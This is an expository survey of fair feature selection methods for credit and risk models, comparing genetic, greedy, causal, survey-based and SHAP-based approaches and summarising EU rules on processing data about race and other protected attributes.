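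Accuracy fell substantially on Adult, which the overall result does not show. With age as the protected attribute, the demographic parity gap fell from 24 points to 15 and the gap in false negative rates from 36 points to 8, but the geometric mean fell from 0.76 to 0.65. A search that puts accuracy first should have done better, since the full set of features was one of the subsets it could choose. Small losses may have accumulated, because each time the algorithm copies a slightly less accurate candidate into the next generation and the most accurate one is lost, the accuracy needed to make the next shortlist can drop by as much as 0.01.

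### Comparing the two kinds of search

In a 2023 paper also titled *Fair Feature Selection*, Brookhouse and Freitas compared their algorithm with a Pareto algorithm on the same 21 problems. They adapted the Pareto algorithm from Rehman and colleagues, giving it the same accuracy measure and first generation as their own, with the average of the four fairness measures as its second objective. Both algorithms selected features for a random forest.

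A Pareto search produces many subsets, so Brookhouse and Freitas first picked one from each front using their own accuracy-first rule. The lexicographic algorithm was more accurate on 18 of the 21 problems, with an average geometric mean of 0.78 against 0.71. On each of the four fairness measures, it did better on 11 problems and worse on 10, and none of the fairness differences was statistically significant.

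They then compared the lexicographic subset with every subset on the Pareto algorithm's front. On 18 problems, the lexicographic subset beat more of these subsets on both fairness and accuracy than beat it. On 10 problems, no subset beat it on both. Most of the Pareto algorithm's subsets were either fairer but less accurate than the lexicographic subset, or more accurate but less fair. Adult with age was again an exception, as 71% of the Pareto algorithm's subsets were at least as accurate as the lexicographic one. A later section covers how to compare whole fronts.

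The comparison is less conclusive than the count of 18 to 3 suggests. Twelve of the 21 problems come from two small datasets of Portuguese school students, and several of these treat features such as weekend drinking or being in a romantic relationship as sensitive. The significance test treats all 21 problems as independent evidence, but problems that share the same students are not independent.

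The two algorithms' results also seem to come from different amounts of test data. On the mathematics dataset, all six consistency scores for the Pareto algorithm are whole multiples of 1/200, as a single test set of 40 students with five neighbours each would produce. The lexicographic algorithm's scores are not multiples of 1/200, so they are probably averages over several test sets. If so, chance affected the Pareto results more. In one of the school problems, the Pareto subset gave both groups the same false negative rate but false positive rates 80 percentage points apart, a difference that could be due to a handful of students.

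The evidence weakly favours putting accuracy first when accuracy is the lender's priority. A Pareto search is still more useful to a lender that has not decided how much accuracy it would give up, because the lender can see the options before choosing.

### Faster searches with fairness constraints

Training thousands of models is practical for a dataset with 20 features and a fast classifier, but much less so with thousands of features. In *Fast Feature Selection with Fairness Constraints*, Quinzan, Khanna and colleagues (2023) use orthogonal matching pursuit to train fewer models. Ordinary forward selection trains a separate model for every feature it might add. Matching pursuit trains one model on the current features and calculates which of the others would most improve the fit if the model began to use them. In linear regression, these are the features that correlate most strongly with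 the model's errors.

The version by Quinzan and colleagues also spreads the work over many processors. They measure its speed by the number of rounds that must run one after another, which grows exponentially more slowly than in a purely sequential search. They prove that the selected features come close to the best possible fit for many kinds of model, including logistic regression, and find the algorithm competitive with leading selectors on real and synthetic data.

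Earlier guarantees for fast greedy selection required diminishing returns, meaning that a feature adds less when the model already has more features. In the lender's table, postcode adds 0.01 to the AUC of a model that uses only repayment history, but 0.03 once the model also has income, so returns increase. The guarantees of Quinzan and colleagues allow for some increase in returns.

Their fairness constraints must be downward-closed, meaning that if a set of features is allowed, every subset of it must be too. A rule such as "use at most two features from this list of proxies" qualifies, but a limit on the demographic parity gap does not, because removing a feature can widen the gap, as removing gender did in Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring example. The algorithm therefore restricts which features a model may use together, and the lender still has to measure the resulting gap.

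### Constructing new features before selecting

A selector that drops a proxy also loses the legitimate information the proxy contained. Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan (2021), in *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness*, try to recover some of it. Their system, FairExp, builds new features from the old ones by adding, multiplying, taking logarithms, or calculating averages and other statistics within categories. It then selects from the old and new features together. A feature's complexity is the number of original columns it uses plus the number of operations. With complexity limited to four, the 21 original columns of the German Credit dataset produce about 7,500 features.

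FairExp searches in two phases. It first goes through the features from the simplest up, adding each one that raises the F1 score in cross-validation and dropping any that have become redundant. It then removes features one at a time whenever this improves fairness, and checks after each removal whether restoring a feature removed earlier would help. The user can choose from the resulting Pareto front or set weights for F1 score and fairness.

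Within each set of people who share the same admissible features, the fairness measure divides one group's odds of a favourable prediction by the other group's. If the lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the odds are 1.5 and 1, so the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 shows no discrimination, and Salazar and colleagues rescale the distance from 1 so that 100 is the best possible score.

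The table shows the average results for logistic regression, with both scores out of 100. The classifier in the second row uses all the original features except the protected attribute and, on Adult, marital status, which Salazar and colleagues treat as inadmissible.

| Features | Adult, F1 | Adult, fairness | COMPAS, F1 | COMPAS, fairness | German Credit, F1 | German Credit, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
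| All original features | 68 | 22 | 66 | 52 | 78 | 70 |
| Protected and inadmissible features dropped | 61 | 87 | 66 | 89 | 78 | 83 |
| FairExp | 64 | 81 | 67 | 91 | 81 | 100 |
| NSGA-II on constructed features | 70 | 16 | 65 | 68 | 79 | 57 |

Dropping the features worked nearly as well as FairExp. FairExp's F1 score on Adult was three points higher, but its fairness score was lower on average and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 across five test sets. On COMPAS, the two methods performed almost the same. On German Credit, approving every loan would give an F1 score of 82, which is higher than FairExp's. FairExp took about 45 hours on Adult, compared with nine seconds for dropping the features.

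NSGA-II did poorly on fairness with so many features to search. Salazar and colleagues found that it often got stuck on subsets that favoured one objective. They also added SeqSel's independence tests to FairExp to guarantee causal fairness. This raised the fairness score on Adult from 81 to 85, but lowered it on COMPAS from 91 to 78 and on German Credit from 100 to 67.

Some of the constructed features are questionable. One that FairExp selected on Adult replaces each person's marital status with the standard deviation of local-government employment among people of that status. Everyone with the same marital status gets the same number, so the feature still identifies marital status unless two statuses share a value. Salazar and colleagues nevertheless consider it unbiased because its average is about the same for men and women. Another feature, on German Credit, replaces the number of a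 borrower's existing loans with the share of older people among borrowers with that number, which keeps precisely the part of the loan count that reveals age.

### Penalising named features

*A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (Khadka and Paudel, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The method penalises features that the developer has named as biased, along with features connected to them. The earlier methods in this section all measure unfairness during the search or apply a constraint that someone has set.

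At each step, a neural network receives the current subset as a string of ones and zeros and chooses a feature to add or remove. A decision-tree-based classifier trained on the new subset provides an AUC. The reward is

AUC − direct penalty − indirect penalty − size penalty + bonus

The direct penalty is a fixed cost for every biased feature in the subset. The indirect penalty applies to features that a graph of correlations links to a biased one, and is larger for closer links. The size penalty applies to subsets outside a chosen range, and the bonus goes to features that the developer wants to keep. After each series of steps, the program adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. (The printed formula adds the indirect and size penalties, but the pseudocode subtracts them, which is clearly what Khadka and Paudel intended.)

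In the paper's example, age is biased and has a direct penalty of 8. Education is linked to age at a distance of 1.5, so its penalty is 3 divided by 1.5, or 2. Income has no link to age and no penalty. A subset with all three features has a total penalty of 10. A perfect model's AUC is only 0.5 higher than that of guessing, so with these values the penalties would outweigh any possible gain in accuracy.

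Khadka and Paudel tested the method on loans from Home Credit, a company that lends to people with little or no credit history. They labeled features such as age, gender and marital status as biased, and gave bonuses for income, loan amount and annuity. The program selected eight of the 158 features, including a rating of the client's region and whether the client works in a different city from home. The resulting model had a higher AUC and a lower "bias score" than a random forest and a logistic regression.

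But the bias score is the sum of the direct and indirect penalties, which the program had learned to avoid. Khadka and Paudel did not compare approval rates or error rates between men and women or between age groups, so no measured gap between people supports their conclusion that lowering bias need not reduce accuracy. The regional rating could also be a proxy for ethnicity, and it would incur no penalty unless the developer had data on ethnicity and had named ethnicity as biased.

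The approach needs protected attributes to find the correlated features, but not in the held-out data, so it would suit a lender that already has a good list of proxies. Because it uses linear, pairwise correlations, it misses features that predict a protected attribute only in combination.

### Scoring each feature's effect on fairness

A lender may already have a model and want to know which features cause its gap. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, propose two scores for this. The occlusion score of feature j is

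gap without j − gap with all features

where the lender trains a new model without j and measures its gap. A negative score means that the feature makes the gap wider. For the permutation score, the lender keeps the feature but shuffles its values among people before training, which destroys its connection with the outcome and the group. Both require one extra model per feature, or 21 models for a dataset with 20 features.

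For the lender's full set, postcode has an occlusion score of 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04 and income a score of 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. Removing both would narrow the gap by ten points, from 12 to 2, rather than the six points given by adding their scores, because each feature partly takes the other's place when only one is missing. If two proxies are identical, both score zero, since removing only one leaves the gap unchanged.

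Little and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the occlusion score by training many small models, each on a random sample of the people and features. A feature's score is the average gap of the models trained without it minus the average gap of all the models. They used 2,000 models, each trained on a fifth of the people and a fifth of the features. Any given feature is absent from about 1,600 of them, so the same set of models can be used to score every feature.

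This also makes duplicate features easier to detect, because only about a fifth of the small models contain a given feature's duplicate. But the result describes an average over small random models, not the model that the lender uses. The size of the score also has no direct meaning, because when a fifth of the models contain a feature, the score is only a fifth of the difference between the average gap without the feature and the average gap with it.

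In a simulation with 1,000 people and ten features, five features predicted the outcome, and two of those five also differed between groups. Both scores were strongly negative for those two. In the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, the category "husband" had the most negative small-model score. Hours worked per week widened the gap but also improved accuracy, so removing it would involve a trade-off. In the German Credit dataset, loan length and loan amount improved accuracy without harming fairness, but Little and colleagues used gender as the protected attribute, and that dataset does not record gender reliably.

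These tests show that the scores can identify harmful features when it is known or fairly obvious which ones are harmful. Little and colleagues did not use the scores to select a subset of features, so the tests don't show how far the gap would fall if a lender removed the worst-scoring features.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, find the features responsible for procedural unfairness and then correct the model. Both of their correction methods also made outcomes fairer, with a slight loss of performance.

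### Predicting the effect of removal without retraining

In *REFRESH*, Sharma, Dutta and colleagues (2023) consider a lender that has already selected features for accuracy and later wants a fairer model without starting again. They train one model on all the available features and calculate SHAP values, which are Shapley values applied to individual predictions. For each borrower, the SHAP values add up to the difference between that borrower's prediction and the average prediction. Subtracting a feature's SHAP value from the prediction therefore gives a rough estimate of what the model would have predicted without that feature.

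The estimate is poor when features are correlated. If postcode and county carry the same information and the model uses only postcode, postcode gets all the credit. Subtracting postcode's value then estimates the output of a model that lacks this information, but a model retrained without postcode would get it from county.

REFRESH therefore groups strongly correlated features and subtracts the values of a whole group at once. It calculates the gap that the resulting estimated predictions would produce and ranks the groups by that gap. The lender then removes features in the groups that seem most harmful, adds previously rejected features from groups that seem to help, and trains new models to check.

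Sharma and colleagues tested this approach on a version of the Home Credit data with 307,511 loans and 466 features, starting from a model that used 184 features. They removed up to 50 features and added up to 50, in steps of five, which gave 121 models to train. Many of these were fairer but had a lower AUC. One was slightly fairer and had a slightly higher AUC, though it used more features than the original. On COMPAS, the fairest model used only the number of prior offences.

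The protected attributes were never inputs to the models. A developer using REFRESH does not need to see them either, because an outside party that holds them can calculate the gap from the predictions and return a single number.

Grouping made the estimates much more accurate. The predicted AUC was close to that of a retrained model when Sharma and colleagues removed whole groups, but always too low when they removed single features. They report this check for AUC and say the fairness estimates behaved similarly.

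Grouping the features still fails to capture information that is spread thinly over many of them. In the earlier example of a hundred weak, independent proxies, any two have a correlation of only about 0.01 in the whole population. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold for grouping at 0.7, so every feature would be in its own group. If one group were removed, the remaining features could still provide much of the same information about race. They acknowledge that the method works less well when the features do not divide neatly into separate groups, and they do not claim that it finds the best subset.

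### Chance results and changes of classifier

A search that tests more subsets on the same held-out people is more likely to find one that looks fair by luck. Suppose the held-out data contain 60 borrowers aged 25 or under and 240 older ones, roughly the proportions in German Credit, and that classifiers approve about 70% of applicants. The measured demographic parity gap then has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. If the search tests 100 subsets, each with a true gap of 10 points, and their errors are independent, about four will appear to have a gap of less than one point. The search will pick one of those, and new applicants will still face a gap of 10 points.

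In practice the errors are not independent, because similar subsets produce similar predictions for the same people. That makes lucky results rarer, but they can still occur because a genetic algorithm may test thousands of subsets. The usual protection is to measure the chosen subset again on people whose data was not used in the search. Brookhouse and Freitas did this by running their cross-validation only within the training data. Rehman and colleagues used held-out data to guide the search and describe no further test set, so their smallest gaps would probably be larger on new data.

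Error rates are harder to estimate than approval rates because each is computed on only some of the people. At the base rates in German Credit, about 25 of the 60 younger borrowers and 65 of the older ones would default. With a false positive rate of 30%, the standard error of the gap in false positive rates is about 11 points. A wrapper that uses equalized odds on a dataset of this size therefore selects features largely on noise.

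A subset that is fair with one classifier may not be fair with another. When Salazar and colleagues ran FairExp with gradient boosting (a series of decision trees) instead of logistic regression, the fairness score fell from 91 to 64 on Adult, from 78 to 41 on COMPAS and from 89 to 58 on German Credit. They suggest that gradient boosting selects features itself during training, for accuracy alone. Gradient boosting can also extract more information from a disguised proxy. Logistic regression gives the recoded marital status a single weight, so it can only rank the statuses by their codes, whereas a decision tree can isolate the code for "married". A lender that changes its classifier has to measure the fairness gap again, and may have to repeat the search.

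## Selecting features by people's judgments of fairness

A wrapper may keep a postcode because it narrows the gap between groups, even if most people would think it unfair to judge a borrower by it. SeqSel can rule this out by starting from a list of admissible features, but someone has to write the list. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, ask a large number of people which features are fair to use and select features according to their answers. They call this procedural fairness. (Belitz and colleagues use the same name for their automated method, which penalises unequal outcomes and consults nobody.)

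Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ask people to judge the fairness of features because a dataset doesn't show whether a feature reflects a voluntary choice, is private, or can be measured reliably. A count of past bankruptcies and a questionnaire about attitudes to bankruptcy might predict default equally well, but the questionnaire answers are harder to trust.

### The share of people who accept every feature

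Let U be the people in the survey and U_f those who think it fair to use feature f. The procedural fairness of a set of features F is

fairness(F) = |⋂ U_f| / |U|

where the intersection runs over every feature in F. This is the share of people who consider all the features in the set fair. Suppose the lender asks five people about three features:

| Person | Repayment history | Income | Postcode |
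|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| 2 | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| 3 | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| 4 | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| 5 | Fair | Unfair | Fair |

Repayment history alone has a fairness of 1, and adding income lowers it to 3/5. All three features together have a fairness of 1/5, although two people in five accept the postcode, the least popular feature. The lender therefore needs each person's answers, not just the approval rate for each feature.

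A feature set's score counts only the people who accept every feature in it, so large sets score badly. If 90% of people accept each of ten features and their objections are unrelated, only about 35% accept all ten.

The calculation needs no data on borrowers' race, or even any loan records. (The next section covers other methods that work without protected attributes.)

### Judgments that depend on a feature's effects

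People may change their minds about whether a feature is fair when they learn how it affects accuracy or error rates. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore define two variants of the measure. If a feature raises accuracy, the first variant counts the people who would consider it fair knowing that. If a feature widens the gap in error rates between groups, the second counts only the people who would still consider it fair knowing that. For example, person 5 might stop accepting the postcode on learning that it widens the gap, which would lower its approval from 2/5 to 1/5.

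People judge whether an effect is acceptable, but the developer uses data to find out whether the effect exists, because people are bad at predicting it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues train a model on each feature alone. They count an increase in accuracy, or in the gap between groups, if it is at least 5% of the difference between a model with no features and a model with all of them. Measuring the effect on accuracy therefore requires past outcomes, and only measuring the effect on the gap requires data on protected attributes.

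Testing each feature alone can miss what features reveal in combination. Neither of the two coins described earlier would widen the gap by itself, so people would judge both without knowing that the pair reveals the group.

### What people accept

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of two datasets, 200 workers answered yes-or-no questions about every feature. The datasets were COMPAS, with nine features, and a record of stops by the New York police in 2011, with thirty features used to predict whether the person was carrying an illegal weapon. The researchers did not define "fair" in the questions because they wanted to capture people's intuitions.

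The table gives exact figures from an earlier survey of 100 workers about the COMPAS features, which Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) reported in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*.

| Feature | Fair if it raises racial disparity | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| Degree of the charge | 69% | 85% | 91% |
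| Juvenile felonies | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 53% | 65% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| Age | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Gender | 24% | 26% | 55% |
| Race | 17% | 21% | 42% |

The workers' acceptance of protected attributes depended partly on accuracy. Twice as many accepted race when they assumed that it made predictions more accurate, and a majority accepted gender under the same assumption.

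Workers rated the features in the police data similarly. They gave the highest ratings to features directly related to a crime, such as suspicion of a violent offence, and lower ratings to vague signs such as "acting furtively". Sex and race were again near the bottom. In the 2018 COMPAS survey, very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and liberal workers' approval fell more when a feature increased disparity.

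### Finding a good set quickly

A developer can use these answers to find either the most accurate set of features whose unfairness is below some limit or the least unfair set that reaches some level of accuracy. Trying every subset means training 512 models for the nine COMPAS features and more than a billion for the thirty police features.

A property called submodularity makes a faster search possible. The unfairness of a set, which is 1 minus its fairness, is the share of people who object to at least one feature in it. Each person counts once, however many features they object to. In the five-person example, adding the postcode to repayment history adds persons 2, 3 and 4 to the objectors. Adding it to repayment history and income adds only persons 2 and 3, because person 4 already objected to income.

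In general, a function is submodular if an addition to a small set increases it at least as much as the same addition to a larger set that contains the small one. For unfairness, this means that

unf(S ∪ {f}) − unf(S) ≥ unf(T ∪ {f}) − unf(T)

whenever T contains S and f is not in T. The proof is short. Anyone who accepts every feature in T also accepts every feature in S, so every person lost by adding f to T would also be lost by adding it to S. The same argument covers both variants, which only change who counts as accepting each feature.

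Grgić-Hlača and colleagues use two algorithms by Iyer and Bilmes. The one that maximises accuracy under a limit on unfairness gives each feature a fixed unfairness score, based on the objections it would add to the current set. It looks for the features that add the most accuracy while keeping their total score within the limit, recalculates the scores for the new set, and repeats.

Because unfairness is submodular, the sum of the increases from adding each feature separately never understates the true unfairness of the full set. If the lender starts with repayment history, adding only income raises unfairness by 40 percentage points, and adding only postcode raises it by 60. The sum is 100 points, while the true unfairness of the full set is 80%.

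The theoretical guarantees also assume that accuracy has diminishing returns as features are added, which is only roughly true. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore compared the fast searches' results with the true optimum at 21 limits, using all nine COMPAS features and the sixteen most informative police features. The results were close to the optimum in every case.

The search for the most accurate feature set always stayed within its unfairness limit, but the search for the least unfair set sometimes missed its accuracy target. With all thirty police features, it missed 6 of the 21 targets, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

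Loosening the limit can remove features from the best set as well as add them. On COMPAS, the best set under strict limits contained prior offences, and details of the charge and juvenile felonies were added as the limit loosened. Once the limit allowed 55% of people to object, age replaced the charge and juvenile features. Age predicts reoffending well, but so many people object to its use that few other features fit within the limit.

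### Accuracy and outcomes

The 2016 study trained logistic regression on all 512 subsets of the COMPAS features. The last three columns show the share of people who accept every feature in the subset, first without information about effects and then under the two variants.

| Features | Accuracy | Fair | Fair given effect on accuracy | Fair given effect on disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
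| Prior offences only | 63.0% | 95% | 97% | 84% |
| Most accurate set | 68.1% | 12% | 34% | 10% |

Prior offences alone provide about 60% of the possible improvement over a model with no features. Without age, gender and race, the highest accuracy was 64.5%, so most of the remaining improvement depends on the three least popular features. (The figures are not entirely consistent. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give 66.9% as the highest accuracy of any model that uses race, but they also list race among the features of the most accurate model.)

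The most accurate set has six features, and 12% of people accepted all six. If people's objections to the features were independent, fewer than 1% would have done so. The figure is higher because the same people tend to object to several features.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured outcome fairness by adding the difference in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants to the difference in false negative rates. This combined gap ranges from 0 to 2. On both COMPAS and the police data, the feature sets that most people accepted had small gaps, while those that few people accepted had gaps of all sizes. The most accurate COMPAS set had a gap of only 0.23, so a developer who looked only at outcomes might use features that 88% of people would not accept as a set.

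Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that the widely accepted features carried little information about race, but they do not expect this to hold on every dataset. Even for COMPAS, the finding calls for caution, because prior arrests had the second-highest discrimination value of the five features that Khodadadian and colleagues scored. Some of the pattern is also automatic, because the feature set that everyone accepts is empty, and a model with no features has no gap.

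Wang and colleagues trained a COMPAS model on three features that were weakly correlated with race. Its predictions still had a demographic parity gap of 18 percentage points.

### Why people disagree

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2018) studied why people judge a feature fair or unfair to use. They surveyed 576 Americans, 196 from Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel that roughly matched the census. In the survey's scenario, a judge used the COMPAS tool to help decide on bail. The features were ten kinds of information from the tool's questionnaire.

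Each person rated how fair it was to use each feature and also rated the feature on eight properties. The fairness question came before or after the others at random. Four of the properties were whether the feature is reliable, relevant, private and under the defendant's control. The other four were whether it causes people to breach bail, whether it results from belonging to a legally protected group, whether using it harms such groups, and whether using it creates a vicious cycle.

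Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Support fell to 68% for substance abuse, 46% for personality, 26% for the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% for education and behaviour at school. Most workers rated five of the ten features unfair, although none of the ten is a protected attribute. The panel ranked the features similarly, but its members disagreed even more.

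A logistic regression used a person's ratings of the eight properties to predict whether that person would call a feature fair. It was right 88% of the time for the workers, compared with about 57% for always guessing "fair", and 87% of the time for the panel. Relevance mattered most. Each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgment by about 2.5.

The two properties related to discrimination had no significant effect, whereas in the earlier surveys approval fell when a feature increased disparity. The results may differ because the earlier surveys told people to suppose that the disparity existed, while here people had to guess, and their guesses varied widely.

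A single set of weights predicted most people's judgments, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason similarly about fairness but disagree about the facts, especially about what causes what. If they are right, better evidence on questions such as whether unstable housing leads people to breach bail might bring judgments of fairness closer together.

Another possible explanation is that people who dislike a feature call it irrelevant to justify their dislike. In a pilot survey, the ratings of the properties were distributed in much the same way when respondents weren't asked about fairness, but this doesn't rule out that some individuals reason this way.

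The disagreement is also a problem for causal feature selection, because a developer who asked people for a causal graph would probably get several incompatible ones.

### Surveys on lending and insurance

Most of this evidence concerns criminal justice, where people readily accept a person's record as relevant. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) asked 1,095 Americans to rate the fairness of data that car insurers might use, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). Accident history averaged 4.07, speeding tickets 3.98, hard braking and sharp turning 3.20, and credit scores 2.76.

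Dutch respondents were stricter. In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) surveyed 999 people about ways to set premiums. Only two factors scored above the midpoint for fairness: driving behaviour recorded by a tracker, and the car's top speed. Postcode, age, gender and house number scored below it. An insurer that set a strict threshold on such fairness ratings would have few features left.

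Respondents who thought the practices were logical also tended to think them fair, and perceived logic explained 84% of the variation in fairness ratings. Relevance was similarly important in the bail study. But the Dutch analysis compares people rather than features, so some of the relationship may come from a general tendency to agree with survey statements.

What people say may also differ from what they do. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that someone might object to an insurance discount for walking 10,000 steps a day and still buy the cheaper policy. An experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that studies behaviour and policy, suggests that some objections do affect choices. Participants moved twice as much money away from banks whose loan algorithms used information that could imply sex or ethnicity, such as postcode and salary.

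*I think this is fair* (2025) describes a study on credit ratings in which 30 people without AI expertise chose which features to prioritise, which fairness measures to apply and what limits to set. Their decisions were more complex than experts' usual practice, which suggests that yes-or-no answers about single features miss some of what people think.

### Whose judgments count

Of the 100 workers in the 2016 survey, 84 were white and only three were Black, although the survey was about racial disparity in criminal justice. 87% of the white workers would still accept the use of prior offences as a feature if it increased that disparity, compared with 10 of the 16 non-white workers. Sixteen people are too few to establish a difference between the groups, but the overall figure of 83% could hide one because it mostly reflects the views of people whom the disparity would not harm.

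Even a representative survey would have this problem. If a feature harms 5% of the population and everyone else accepts it, its fairness is 95%. The variant that accounts for disparity helps only if the majority cares about the harm. A developer could instead require a minimum level of acceptance within each group. That would require a larger and more diverse survey, but it still wouldn't require data on borrowers' race.

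*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that people of different political views ranked features for bail decisions in the same order, but that left-leaning people rated them less fair. The same threshold on fairness ratings might therefore exclude a feature in one region and allow it in another with different politics, even if people in both rank the features the same way.

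Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that domain experts could answer instead of Mechanical Turk workers, and do not claim that the workers are the right people to ask. Experts might reach different conclusions. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) concludes that US risk assessment should consider age and sex, but not race, when deciding whether two defendants are similar. Most people in the 2016 survey rejected all three as features.

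Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, object that people's judgments can bring in hidden prejudice and are expensive to collect. A developer who chooses features without a survey may be just as prejudiced, and a survey at least makes the judgments visible. The expense is harder to avoid because the number of questions grows with the number of features. Answering three questions about each of nine features takes a few minutes, but the Home Credit data that Sharma and colleagues used has 466 features, which would mean about 1,400 questions per person.

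Public approval also doesn't determine what is right. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that a practice can be wrong even if most people accept it, and that many people's dislike of taxes is no reason to abolish them. A survey is therefore better suited to identifying features whose use needs justification than to justifying their use.

### Fair inputs and fair processes

A procedure's fairness depends on more than its inputs. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) lists six components of fair procedure from earlier work by Leventhal: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, bias suppression and correctability. A lender could use only repayment history, which everyone in the five-person example accepts, and still refuse to correct mistakes in it.

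Wang and colleagues raise a related objection, that a list of features doesn't describe how a model uses them. They call a model procedurally fair if it reaches its decisions about similar people from different groups in a similar way. Their test has three steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from each group and match each of them with the most similar person in the other group, which gives 100 pairs.
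2. Calculate SHAP values for everyone, to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.
3. Test whether the SHAP values of the two groups have different distributions. A p-value above 0.05 counts as fair.

On COMPAS, a neural network with race as an input passed the test with an average p-value of 0.62, even though its demographic parity gap was 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that using an unfair feature does not necessarily make the process unfair.

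Conversely, features that everyone accepts could still produce an unfair process, and this possibility is more worrying for a developer who selects features by survey. Wang and colleagues did not test it. To build models that should pass, they assumed that features with little correlation to the protected attribute would give a fair process. But examples are easy to construct. If everyone accepted the two coins, the pair would have a procedural fairness of 1, yet a model could still use it to separate the groups.

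The COMPAS result is weaker evidence than it looks, because failing to find a difference among 100 pairs doesn't show that none exists. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the test detected some unfair models only with more pairs.

The test can also pass models that most people would consider unfair. Suppose the lender's model uses postcode but not race. Two people with the same postcode, income and repayment history then have identical SHAP values, whatever their race. The test detects a proxy only when good matches are hard to find, so if the data contain enough such pairs, the model passes however heavily it penalises postcodes where most residents are Black.

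Poor matches can make a fair model look unfair. On the German Credit dataset, a model that should have passed easily had an average p-value of 0.53 when Wang and colleagues searched for matches among 200 people, and 0.71 when they searched among all 1,000.

Bian and You add that the result depends on the technique used to explain the model. Wang and colleagues compared three techniques and got nearly the same results, though only for logistic regression.

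The same test can select features. Wang and colleagues apply it to the SHAP values of one feature at a time, remove the features whose values differ significantly between groups, and retrain the model. On the Adult dataset, the test flagged sex and relationship in every run, and sometimes working hours and race.

Removing the flagged features lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points on the eight real datasets. However, Wang and colleagues had deliberately made six of the eight original models more unfair, by resampling the data or rewarding a larger gap during training, so the loss could differ for an ordinary model. Unlike the basic survey measure, the method also requires everyone's protected attribute, which it uses to form the pairs.

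## Selecting features when protected attributes are restricted or missing

A lender that doesn't know its borrowers' race can use only some of the methods described so far. The table shows where each family of methods needs the protected attribute.

| Method family | To choose features | To audit the results | As an input for new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the protected attribute | No | Yes | No |
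| Ordinary feature selectors | No | Yes | No |
| Dependence scores | Yes, for past borrowers | Yes | No |
| Causal tests (SeqSel, FairCFS) | Yes, for past borrowers | Yes | No |
| Wrappers that measure a gap | Yes, for held-out borrowers | Yes | No |
| Penalties on named features | Only to find related features | Yes | No |
| Surveys of what people consider fair | No, unless the questions cover disparity | Yes | No |
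| Separate thresholds for each group (for comparison) | Does not choose features | Yes | Yes |

None of the selectors needs a new applicant's race, so a lender can leave the question off its application form. But the methods that look for proxies in the data require past borrowers' race, and so does measuring the gap between groups.

### When a lender may collect the data

In the EU, the main obstacle is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The annotated legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories as race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, health, genetic data, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data that identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European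 lender can compare men with women under the ordinary rules on personal data, but needs an exception to compare racial groups.

One exception covers processing that a law allows for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, relied on this exception. It let the providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, such as a bank that buys its credit model from another company, and the providers and users of other AI systems.

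The lender has to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for detecting and correcting the bias.
- The lender limits reuse of the data, pseudonymises it, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The lender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
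- The lender's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The first condition matters legally for the methods in this section, because a lender that could correct bias effectively without data on race would have no grounds under Article 4a to process that data. The ban on sharing makes it hard to use an outside auditor. A lender that deletes the data after correcting one model may have to collect it again for the next.

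Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). Lenders can use it before the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus moved those deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Article 9 of the GDPR may also change. A separate omnibus proposes amendments to the GDPR, but at the start of July 2026 it still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

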